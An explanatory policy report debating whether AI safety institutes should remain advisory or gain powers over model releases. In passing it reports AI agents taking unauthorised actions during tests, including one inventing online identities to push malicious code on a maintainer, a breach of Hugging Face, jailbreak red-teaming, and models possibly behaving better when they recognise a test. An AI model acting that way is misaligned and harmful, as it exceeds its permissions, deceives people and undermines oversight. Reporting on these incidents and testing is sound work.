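# Should AI safety institutes stay advisory or become regulators?

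## What AI safety institutes do and which powers they lack

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Most of the institutes are advisory, so they can test, report and recommend, but they cannot compel anyone to act. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, and can release one that worried the testers. Politicians in London and Washington now disagree openly about whether the institutes should stay advisory, and the disagreement intensified in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems.

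### Where the institutes came from

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers wanted such a body inside the state mainly because developers were testing their own models to no common standard, with results that nobody outside could verify, and because some tests need secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only governments hold. The government also stated in the paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

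Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced the US AI safety institute on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, as Rappler reported in *US to launch AI safety institute*. Her department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. According to the department's founding announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to run tests, and work with the British.

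The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as Kore and Dhawan note in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This report calls them the UK institute and the US centre.

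### What they do all day

Testing AI systems is central to the institutes' work. The UK institute began with four areas: abilities that could help criminals or hostile states, such as hacking or weapons chemistry; effects on society, such as manipulation; the strength of safeguards, which are the measures developers add to prevent harmful use; and loss of control, where a system might deceive its operators or copy itself elsewhere. The institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, and the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the first is a number of models and the second a number of evaluations.

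The UK institute does research to improve its testing. From the start, it worked on the long-standing problem that evaluators underestimate what a system can do because they have not found the right way to draw out an ability. It also publishes some of what it learns. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described a public report based on two years of tests. The institute's staff had timed how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but staff still got round the safety rules of every system they tested. The department added that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations, which is a fairly narrow view of an adviser's role.

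Standards work is closer to telling people what to do, though the standards are mostly voluntary. The US centre's task list from June 2025 includes helping companies write voluntary standards for the security of AI systems. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the UK institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

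International cooperation started early. Britain and the United States agreed to build tests together, run joint exercises on publicly accessible models and exchange staff. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a network of AI safety institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the reasons for the network but also describes an obstacle. Institutes cannot freely share their findings about a model, because these can be both commercially sensitive and militarily useful.

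### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, starts with an agreement. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June also directed agencies to draw up a voluntary framework in which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

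The developer then decides how much access to give. At the least, testers get black-box access, which lets them send requests and read the answers, much as a paying customer would. White-box access also lets them examine the model's inner workings. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have fulfilled it.

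The institutes then test the model. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw or talk a beginner through laboratory work. In others, testers attack the safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to learn how long they hold. In the United States, experts from several agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

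Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer. The UK institute also suggests mitigations. In a written answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces under *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government says the institute's findings have led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". The government is describing its own institute, so this claim calls for some caution. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements". In both countries the developer decides whether to fix the problem, postpone the release, or go ahead.

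### Five powers that go by one name

People who argue about whether an institute should be "regulatory" often have different powers in mind. There are at least five such powers, and a legislature can grant each one separately.

Officials with the power to compel access can require a developer to let them test a model. The power to compel information lets them demand records of how the company trained the model, what its own tests found, and what has gone wrong since. With the power to set conditions, they can allow a release provided that a certain safeguard is in place. The power to delay or forbid release is the one most people associate with the word "regulator". The power to penalise companies, usually with fines, gives them a reason to comply when officials use the other four.

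Two American bills combine these powers differently. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would respond to accidents with systems that are already available. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), explains that companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million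 a day for defying an emergency order. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of November 2026, and neither would give its main power to the US centre.

A legislature could also give an institute only the powers to access models and require information. The institute could then examine any model it asked for but would have no power over its release. This option, which a choice between "advisory" and "regulator" leaves out, might suit someone who wants guaranteed testing but dislikes government vetoes.

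This is how the five powers stood in early December 2026:

| Body | Compel access | Compel information | Set conditions | Delay or forbid release | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| US centre | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: it can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no prior approval | Yes |
| Japan's institute | No | No | No | No | No |
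| South Korea's institute | No | No | No | No | No |

The UK institute is not a statutory regulator, although some web pages list it as one from 2025 onwards. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power, as ITPro reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November a House of Commons committee included the lack of statutory powers to access models in its list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, which the Society for Computers and Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers had promised stronger protections in October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in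 the pledges, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

In the United States, a clause in the June order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, lists the absence of regulatory powers as a trait that Japan's institute shares with the other two.

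Unlike the other institutes, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, both studies general-purpose models and enforces the EU's AI Act. It is different enough that the think tank CFG, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, said it was not a safety institute. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's sale. Another article provides for fines.

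### A law can create an institute without arming it

Statutory footing means that an act of the legislature fixes a body's existence and duties. A legislature can give an institute this footing without making it a regulator, though campaigners sometimes want both.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's safety institute a basis in law but gives the science ministry the powers to investigate and fine companies. The institute therefore still cannot order a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office is in nearly the opposite position. The Commission created it by its own decision in early 2024, but the office exercises powers that the AI Act grants to the Commission.

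Setting an institute's duties in statute would make it harder for a new government to redirect, even if the institute never gained the power to stop a release. The US institute began under an executive order from President Biden, which Trump revoked in his first week back in office. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary announced a new name and new priorities for it, as Investing News Network recounts in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He did not need a vote in Congress to make these changes.

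### Four conditions for control

Safety engineering offers a more exact way to describe what an institute lacks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems come from failures of control, even when every part works as designed. In her account, a controller is a person or body that receives information about a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. A control action is a step the controller takes to change the process, such as ordering a delay. Controllers are arranged in layers. A legislature constrains a regulator, which constrains a company, whose managers constrain the machine operators. Information has to travel back up through every layer.

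Leveson took four conditions for control from earlier work in cybernetics. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way to observe its current state. A thermostat meets all four because it has a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a built-in rule that the boiler warms the room, and a thermometer. If someone cut the wire to the boiler, the thermostat could still measure the temperature accurately, but it could not heat the room.

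Here the process is the development and release of frontier models. The model condition is the one an advisory institute comes closest to meeting on its own, because its researchers work to understand these systems. But the UK government warned at the outset that evaluations might not reveal everything a system can do.

Minimising surprise is a goal about knowledge, so an institute could achieve it while AI became steadily more dangerous, as long as the dangers were foreseen. A regulator needs limits to enforce. The Commons committee found that Britain had not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds, and it wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to set these using the institute's evidence.

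An institute can test models already on sale without the developer's cooperation, as anyone can. Before release, it sees only what the developer chooses to show it, and the same is true of models that a company uses only in-house. This gap matters in practice. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, began during one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved a model that the company had not released.

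An advisory institute also has no power to act on its own, so it must work through the developer or the government, and in Britain the government's powers are limited. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute believed AI abilities might outpace people's capacity to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He responded by asking companies to be transparent and by seeking an international agreement. The human rights committee had already pointed out that British regulators have no power to prevent a release.

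An adviser could still be part of a working system of control. Leveson's condition concerns effect, so a request that developers always honoured would meet it as well as an order would. Separate bodies can also meet the four conditions between them, as long as the body that can observe informs the body that can act in time. How reliably developers honour requests is an empirical question, and the three main positions disagree about where to put the power to act.

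One position is that institutes should stay advisory. In a debate that Parallel Parliament records as *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a British minister told Parliament in January 2026 that close collaboration with the laboratories had opened more than 30 models to testing and was "the best way to proceed". Others would give the institute itself regulatory powers. A contributor to LabourList proposed this in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), arguing that the institute already has the technical expertise a regulator would need. The Commons committee took a third position, that the institute should keep supplying evidence while a separate statutory regulator holds the power to pause training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

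## The case for staying advisory

Supporters of the advisory model argue that a government cannot act sensibly on AI until it understands the technology better. They don't usually claim that frontier models are safe enough to leave alone, but they think a government learns more through a body that developers trust than through one they fear. The people who set up the first two institutes worked on this assumption. Rob Reich, formerly of the US institute, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the Biden administration wanted the institute mainly to design and run tests that companies had already accepted in a set of voluntary commitments. The UK government acknowledged in its institute's founding paper that the work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". At that point the companies had only promised such access, and they had promised it to the institute's predecessor.

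### Why developers might tell an adviser more

To find out how dangerous a model is, a tester needs access before release, while the findings can still lead to changes. The tester also needs a version with fewer safeguards and engineers who will speak frankly about their worries. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after the announcement.

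In late July 2026 the UK institute did 122 test runs of AI agents powered by versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

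An ordinary customer cannot switch off those filters, so the institute could hardly have run this test against the developers' wishes. Seventeen of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's model. If the institute could also have fined Anthropic or held back its next release, the company's lawyers would have had good reason to ask for narrower conditions or to supply only what the law required.

Regulatory power might also make informal conversation less candid. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a possibility the UK institute is studying. She can mention this to an adviser in passing, but if her listener could use the remark to delay a launch, she would probably speak to the legal department first. Her suspicion might then reach the government months later in careful wording, or never.

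A better-informed institute, in turn, gives better advice. Xander Davies leads the UK institute's red team, the staff who attack models as an adversary would. His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. He told The New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and then report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said.

The government can also use what the institute learns to protect other people. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that, after the institute tested Mythos, officials worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). This may be the strongest part of the argument, because the benefit doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill after the test. Even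 if the developer releases the model unchanged, hospitals and banks have had some time to prepare.

The institute might also pass information between companies. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other, and the UK government suggested in 2023 that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". Companies would presumably tell the institute less if it could punish them.

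In the same Lords debate, one peer asked for a statutory power to delay dangerous models, and the minister answered that the regulators of each sector were best placed to judge the risks. She had earlier told another peer, who wanted red lines for AI systems in the promised AI Bill, that the institute was "very well respected by developers", adding, "That is why it has early access." But if developers cooperate because the institute is good at its job, they might well keep cooperating after Parliament gave it powers. Powers would endanger the access only if developers cooperate because the institute cannot punish them. Ministers have mostly praised the institute's skill, which is easier to demonstrate but doesn't settle whether it should have powers.

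### How the AI minister has defended the voluntary system

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing throughout 2026, though he left more room for legislation as the year went on. In February he told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access was "unparalleled globally". He added, "I have seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript), but promised to keep the question under review.

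Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of that committee, pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet than like a medicine. He also said that the institute studies models before release and regulators enforce existing law afterwards. The comparison with the internet is partly sound, since a general-purpose model has countless uses and no trial could cover them all. But a single company decides when to release a frontier model, and nobody had that kind of control over the internet as a whole.

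In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds challenged the division of labour, telling the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that some of those images were already illegal, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In his view, regulators should police such harms. A critic could reply that regulators act after the images have been produced.

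Narayan gave his fullest defence on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not require companies to hand over their models. Narayan said he cared about the outcome more than the legal mechanism. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, although none of these companies trained its models in Britain or had incorporated there. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by statute. He argued that Britain had used "state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification", and that anyone who wanted to replace this approach had to show that an alternative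 would work as well.

That is a reasonable burden of proof for a system that works, although the comparison will need repeating because further parts of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August, less than a month after Narayan spoke. He also called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability". He meant this as a reason not to disturb the arrangement, but it could equally be a reason to secure access by law, in case a company changes its mind.

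Maynard then asked whether Britain could stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan conceded that it could not, and said it could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either. He concluded that the country had to prepare for the risks because it could not contain them all. If he is right, a power to stop releases would not be enough on its own. That power might still be worth having for the models Britain could block, particularly if those were the most dangerous at the time.

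By August several AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and Narayan, now in the cabinet, faced the question again. He told Reuters that access to almost every Western frontier model before deployment was "really, really unique". He said that if regulation came to look like a better way to protect the public, "of course, we will look at it". In October he went a little further and promised, as ITPro reported, to "legislate wherever necessary". He also urged developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no law to enforce this request.

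His refusal to rule out legislation seems less bold given the government's earlier promises. Asked about mandatory testing in July 2025, Feryal Clark, then a minister in the same department, said the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. His refusal also complicates the argument for an institute without powers. If companies cooperate partly to make a new law seem unnecessary, some of the institute's access depends on powers that Parliament might grant later. The institute would then do best if the threat of regulation stayed credible but ministers never carried it out, which may be hard to sustain for long. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Ros Taylor (2026) described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

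### Why a legal pass mark may be premature

Another argument for the advisory model, which would hold even if developers were equally open with a regulator, is that the science of testing is too young for regulation. In 2023 the UK government admitted that its institute's evaluations had limits and said they were not pass/fail tests. In December 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, said officials could hardly recommend best practices for safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Insurance Journal, 2024). She also said that users could easily get round some of the developers' protections.

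A legal pass mark would rely too heavily on these uncertain results. If testers missed a dangerous ability, the developer could release the model with undeserved official approval. If a test overestimated the danger, the regulator would hold back a useful product, and the developer would have good grounds to challenge the decision in court. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models to pass the particular test in the rulebook.

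Lawmakers would also have to decide what the test covers. As eWeek points out, it could apply to the model alone or to an agent equipped with tools, passwords and internet access. A model that answers questions about hacking may be tolerable in a chat window, while an agent built on the same model can do the hacking itself. Testing only the chat window would miss much of the danger, but to write a rule for agents, lawmakers would have to anticipate many combinations of tools and permissions.

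This argument works best against a law that makes release depend on a test score. It is much weaker against a power to compel access or information, because officials don't need settled science to demand a model for study. Immature science might even justify a stronger right to examine models. Uncertainty doesn't always favour release either, since a cautious person might want the developer to wait if nobody knows which safeguards work. The argument should also weaken with time, because the institutes exist partly to make testing reliable. Kelly made her remark almost two years before the latest British debates, so her successors would need to show that it still holds.

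### Rules that fall behind the models

Kelly had a related reason for keeping her institute out of regulation. In July 2024 she told an audience at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that frontier models were "so new and so dynamic that we really need to be nimble", and added, "It's why we're not a regulatory organization" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). The institute had just issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, and she expected to keep revising even the final version, because what was true then might not be true six months later.

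She gave an example in the same conversation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This was about ten times the computing used to train most models then on sale, and the government treated it as a rough sign of danger. Nine months later, Kelly said that smaller models such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were showing improved abilities. Her institute therefore chose which models to examine by what they could do, regardless of size. An adviser can shift its attention overnight, without waiting for someone to amend a legal threshold.

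The United States once planned to pair an advisory institute with an office that had the legal power to enforce the reporting duty. Kelly explained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, would have the power to demand reports, while her staff would advise on what good testing looked like. The bureau had not finished its rules when she spoke.

Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also worries about how fast the technology moves compared with governments, which she told The New York Times in May 2026 kept her up at night. Her concern could support making the institute a regulator, and she did not say it should stay advisory. If Parliament needs two years to pass a law after a danger appears, ministers might want a body with the power to act already in place. Legislators can also reduce the problem by writing a general duty into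 statute and letting officials revise the technical details. The case against fixed numerical thresholds is much stronger than the case against regulatory powers in general.

International work may benefit from separating measurement from rules. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, imagined the EU demanding a safety score of ten while the United States accepted a five. Companies would still want both governments to use the same scale. Technical bodies can work on that scale before their governments agree on any limit. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute. Australia has copied Britain's voluntary approach, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

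### Dean Ball's objection to licensing

A licensing system would require developers to get official permission before releasing a model. Dean Ball opposed this idea in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a senior policy adviser for AI in the Trump White House, so his former colleagues might have to administer the policy he criticises.

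Frontier models could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, but they also have a vast number of harmless uses. Ball doubts that one licensing body could understand all of this, and he expects AI companies and anti-AI campaigners to put political pressure on it. He objects most to the power it would have. Because so much of the economy may come to run on frontier models, the body would have enormous influence over everyone else, which he calls "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

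Ball also thinks that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work, and he wants a national transparency standard for the most serious risks, building on laws in California and New York. The federal government would pay the US centre and other agencies to test models for threats to national security, which would give the centre more money but no veto. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI systems, would inspect the largest developers and check that their safeguards match their public claims.

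Ball proposes transparency about a few dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods. A legislature could address his worry about scope by limiting a licensing body's power to delay models to those same dangers, which would give it no say over ordinary uses of AI. His objection to concentrated power would remain, because an official who can block a model for one reason may be tempted to use the power for another. Courts and published criteria can restrain such an official, but they cannot remove the temptation. But a few companies already hold great power over the same technology, and they would keep it if no licensing body were created.

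### Enforcing public promises

Some opponents of licensing believe that voluntary commitments can acquire legal force without a new regulator. In September 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give an internal team the authority to make the controls work, and hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team. They also promised that an independent committee of the board would oversee the team and study the auditor's reports.

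The commitment is voluntary, but Cato argues that publishing it gives the government a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against businesses that deceive the public, so it could bring a case against a company that announced these controls and did not run them. Cato likes the arrangement because companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and choose auditors who need no government licence. After an accident, the audit records would also help a court distinguish recklessness from bad luck.

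Cato acknowledges that a new developer who never signed the document would break no promise by ignoring it, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may one day govern them. It also notes that the document does not settle who decides whether controls are "robust", or what penalties the government could impose. Cato fears this vagueness would let the executive punish companies more or less as it pleased.

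A further difficulty, which Cato does not raise, is that the FTC would be enforcing honesty, so a company could avoid trouble by promising little and keeping its word. The commission would also usually act after a promise had been broken, when a dangerous release might already have happened. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the argument that developers speak most freely to people who cannot punish them, because a company has a reason to be guarded with its auditor if the auditor's report can become evidence in an FTC case.

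### Premises that the evidence could test

The case for keeping AI safety institutes advisory depends on several factual claims. It could still hold if one or two were false, but some matter more than others.

- Developers share more because the institute has no powers. If they share because its staff are skilled, or because they want to avoid new laws, this reason for withholding powers is much weaker.
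- The access they give is early and full enough. Maynard told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only a compressed period to test two Anthropic models. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models.
- Developers usually act on serious findings. In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer said that Anthropic had released Fable 5 although the institute had found ways round its safeguards.
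- Cooperation can outlast the people who arranged it. Chris Fall, for instance, resigned as director of the US centre three months after his appointment, as Capacity's *global ai leadership shakeup* records.
- New powers would cost the institute expert staff or foreign partners, and splitting the powers off into another body would not avoid the loss.
- Testing is still too unreliable, and the technology still changes too fast, for binding limits to do more good than harm.
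- When a developer ignores a serious warning, somebody else can act before people are hurt.

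## The case for giving the institute power over releases

People who want the institute to control releases doubt that anyone else will act in time when a developer ignores a warning, and they point out that a developer loses money by delaying a release. Their argument applies even to honest companies, since a company under commercial pressure will sometimes judge its own product too kindly.

### Why a warning may not be enough

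Of Leveson's four conditions for control, an advisory institute most plainly lacks the means to act. At one chemical plant, the computer that ran a reactor was programmed to sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if a fault occurred. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did as programmed. A catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. The alarm worked, but it could help only if someone adjusted the water in time. Similarly, an advisory institute's warning about a model usually helps only if the developer acts on it.

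Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees described commercial pressures, as well as contracts and financial arrangements that can discourage staff from raising concerns. These former employees may not be typical, but the point about thresholds doesn't depend on their accounts.

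A developer that postpones a launch bears much of the cost, while most of the harm from a bad release could fall on strangers. Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, compares this to the banks before 2008 in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026). He calls the UK institute a fire alarm and says the country now needs sprinklers and fire exits. Ritchie wants a separate regulator to hold the power to act, but his reasons for creating that power apply whichever body Parliament gives it to, including the institute.

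Ritchie also doubts that voluntary access will last. Companies currently get a useful free service from the institute, but he thinks they may become less willing to share their models as the models become more dangerous. One reason he gives is that a company could face a negligence claim if it released a model after the institute had told it about a risk. He gives no example of a company that withdrew for this reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the institute would have no recourse if one did.

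*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions it studied had no power to act on the results of its evaluations. These jurisdictions include the EU, and none hosts a frontier developer. Outside the EU, none placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

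### An early critic of voluntary testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) made the case for legal powers when the UK institute was six months old. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. They cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access to their latest models that it had requested. Testers who did get access usually had only black-box access and could not examine the training data.

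The researchers also worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute tests one version of a model and the public uses another. A developer can change a model after the test, and even a small change may override its safety features. An institute with power over releases could insist on testing the final version.

*Safety first?* draws its main comparison with medicines. Drug companies help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The researchers concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That goes too far, because officials later used the UK institute's findings about Mythos to advise companies on their defences, which was useful even though the institute had no veto over releases.

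The researchers acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because testing a general-purpose model reveals little about the products companies build on it. They therefore wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators, with both able to block unsafe models or products. They warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry might have to pay. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was asking for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

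### A serious finding one week before launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer is a week away from releasing a new AI agent when the institute's testers find that it can break into a mock hospital network and take it over without help, succeeding in four of twenty attempts. They tell the developer the same day. The developer replies, perhaps correctly, that the testers used a version without its usual filters, that rival products can do much the same, and that it will fix any remaining problem after launch.

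An advisory institute can ask for the final version, including its filters, and repeat the test. If the developer agrees, they may settle the matter by Wednesday. If the developer refuses, or sends the final version on Friday evening, the institute can still recommend a delay. It can brief ministers, who in Britain can call the chief executive but cannot stop the launch. It can also help the National Cyber Security Centre warn hospitals. That is worth doing anyway, but few hospitals could repair their networks over a weekend.

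The institute could also publish its finding before the developer releases the agent on Monday, but a detailed warning could teach attackers the method, and a vague one would be easy to dismiss. With either warning, the institute might lose its early access to the developer's next model.

An institute that could order a delay would start the same way, and with a cooperative developer it might never need the order. But if the institute and the developer still disagreed on Friday, the institute could forbid the release for 14 days and require the developer to hand over the final version. If the filters stopped the attack, the institute would lift the order, and the developer would have lost up to two weeks of sales. If the attack still worked, the institute could make better filters a condition of release and test the agent again. The developer could meanwhile ask a court to overturn the order.

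An institute and a developer may disagree about whether a model is safe to release when nobody yet knows who is right. If they can't resolve the disagreement, it ends in a release when the institute is only advisory and in a pause when the institute has power over releases. This seems the best argument for giving it that power, because a pause is usually easier to reverse than a release. The argument is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since nobody can recall them once other people have copied them.

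A power to delay releases can still do harm. Lecture notes on Leveson's method from MIT OpenCourseWare list four kinds of unsafe control action: a necessary command is never given, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or continues too long. An advisory institute cannot prevent the first if the developer won't act. An institute with power over releases can, but it may make the other three mistakes. It might order a delay after the launch, or keep the order in force for months because no official wants to take responsibility for lifting it.

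A British order would also have limited reach. If the agent went on sale in America, a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital. Ritchie sees some merit in this objection when the danger can cross borders. But Britain could keep out a model whose main fault was, say, that users could easily draw it into sexual conversations with children. An American order would do more, because many leading developers are in the United States.

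### Why the tester should also decide

The case for having the institute give the order, rather than another body, rests partly on speed. In the invented example, the testers have one week. If they had to persuade a second agency to act, its staff would first need to read the report, question the testers and hear from the developer. Safety engineers often deal with such delays by giving control to the people who receive the information first.

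A second agency might also understand the finding less well. The testers know whether the four successful attacks came from luck or from a method that would improve with practice, and which tests they had no time to run. They can put some of this in a report, but officials who didn't watch the tests may struggle to judge how much a result of four in twenty should worry them. The second agency could hire its own experts, though it would probably have to compete with the institute for them.

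Developers would also take the institute's findings more seriously if it could stop a launch. They would have to respond to the findings before release and could not simply promise to look into the problem. The Ada Lovelace researchers thought that existing evaluations suited companies better than the public, and that approval powers would help officials develop tests in the public interest. Testers might also take more care if a mistake could cost a company millions of pounds.

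But an institute with power over releases would have a stake in defending its own results. Officials who have stopped a launch because of a test may be slow to admit that the test was poor. Another agency, or at least a court, might notice the mistake sooner.

### What the supporters want

The most detailed plan for turning an institute into a regulator is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI, wrote British and American versions in 2025. In the British version, the institute would become an independent regulator under the science department and issue three kinds of licence:

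- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and would have to explain how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down.
- Data centres and cloud companies above a certain computing capacity would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

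A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut down models or applications.

In the American version, ControlAI would have Congress move the institute out of the Commerce Department and give it permanent legal authority. Commissioners from both parties would lead it for staggered terms, and fees from the companies could fund it.

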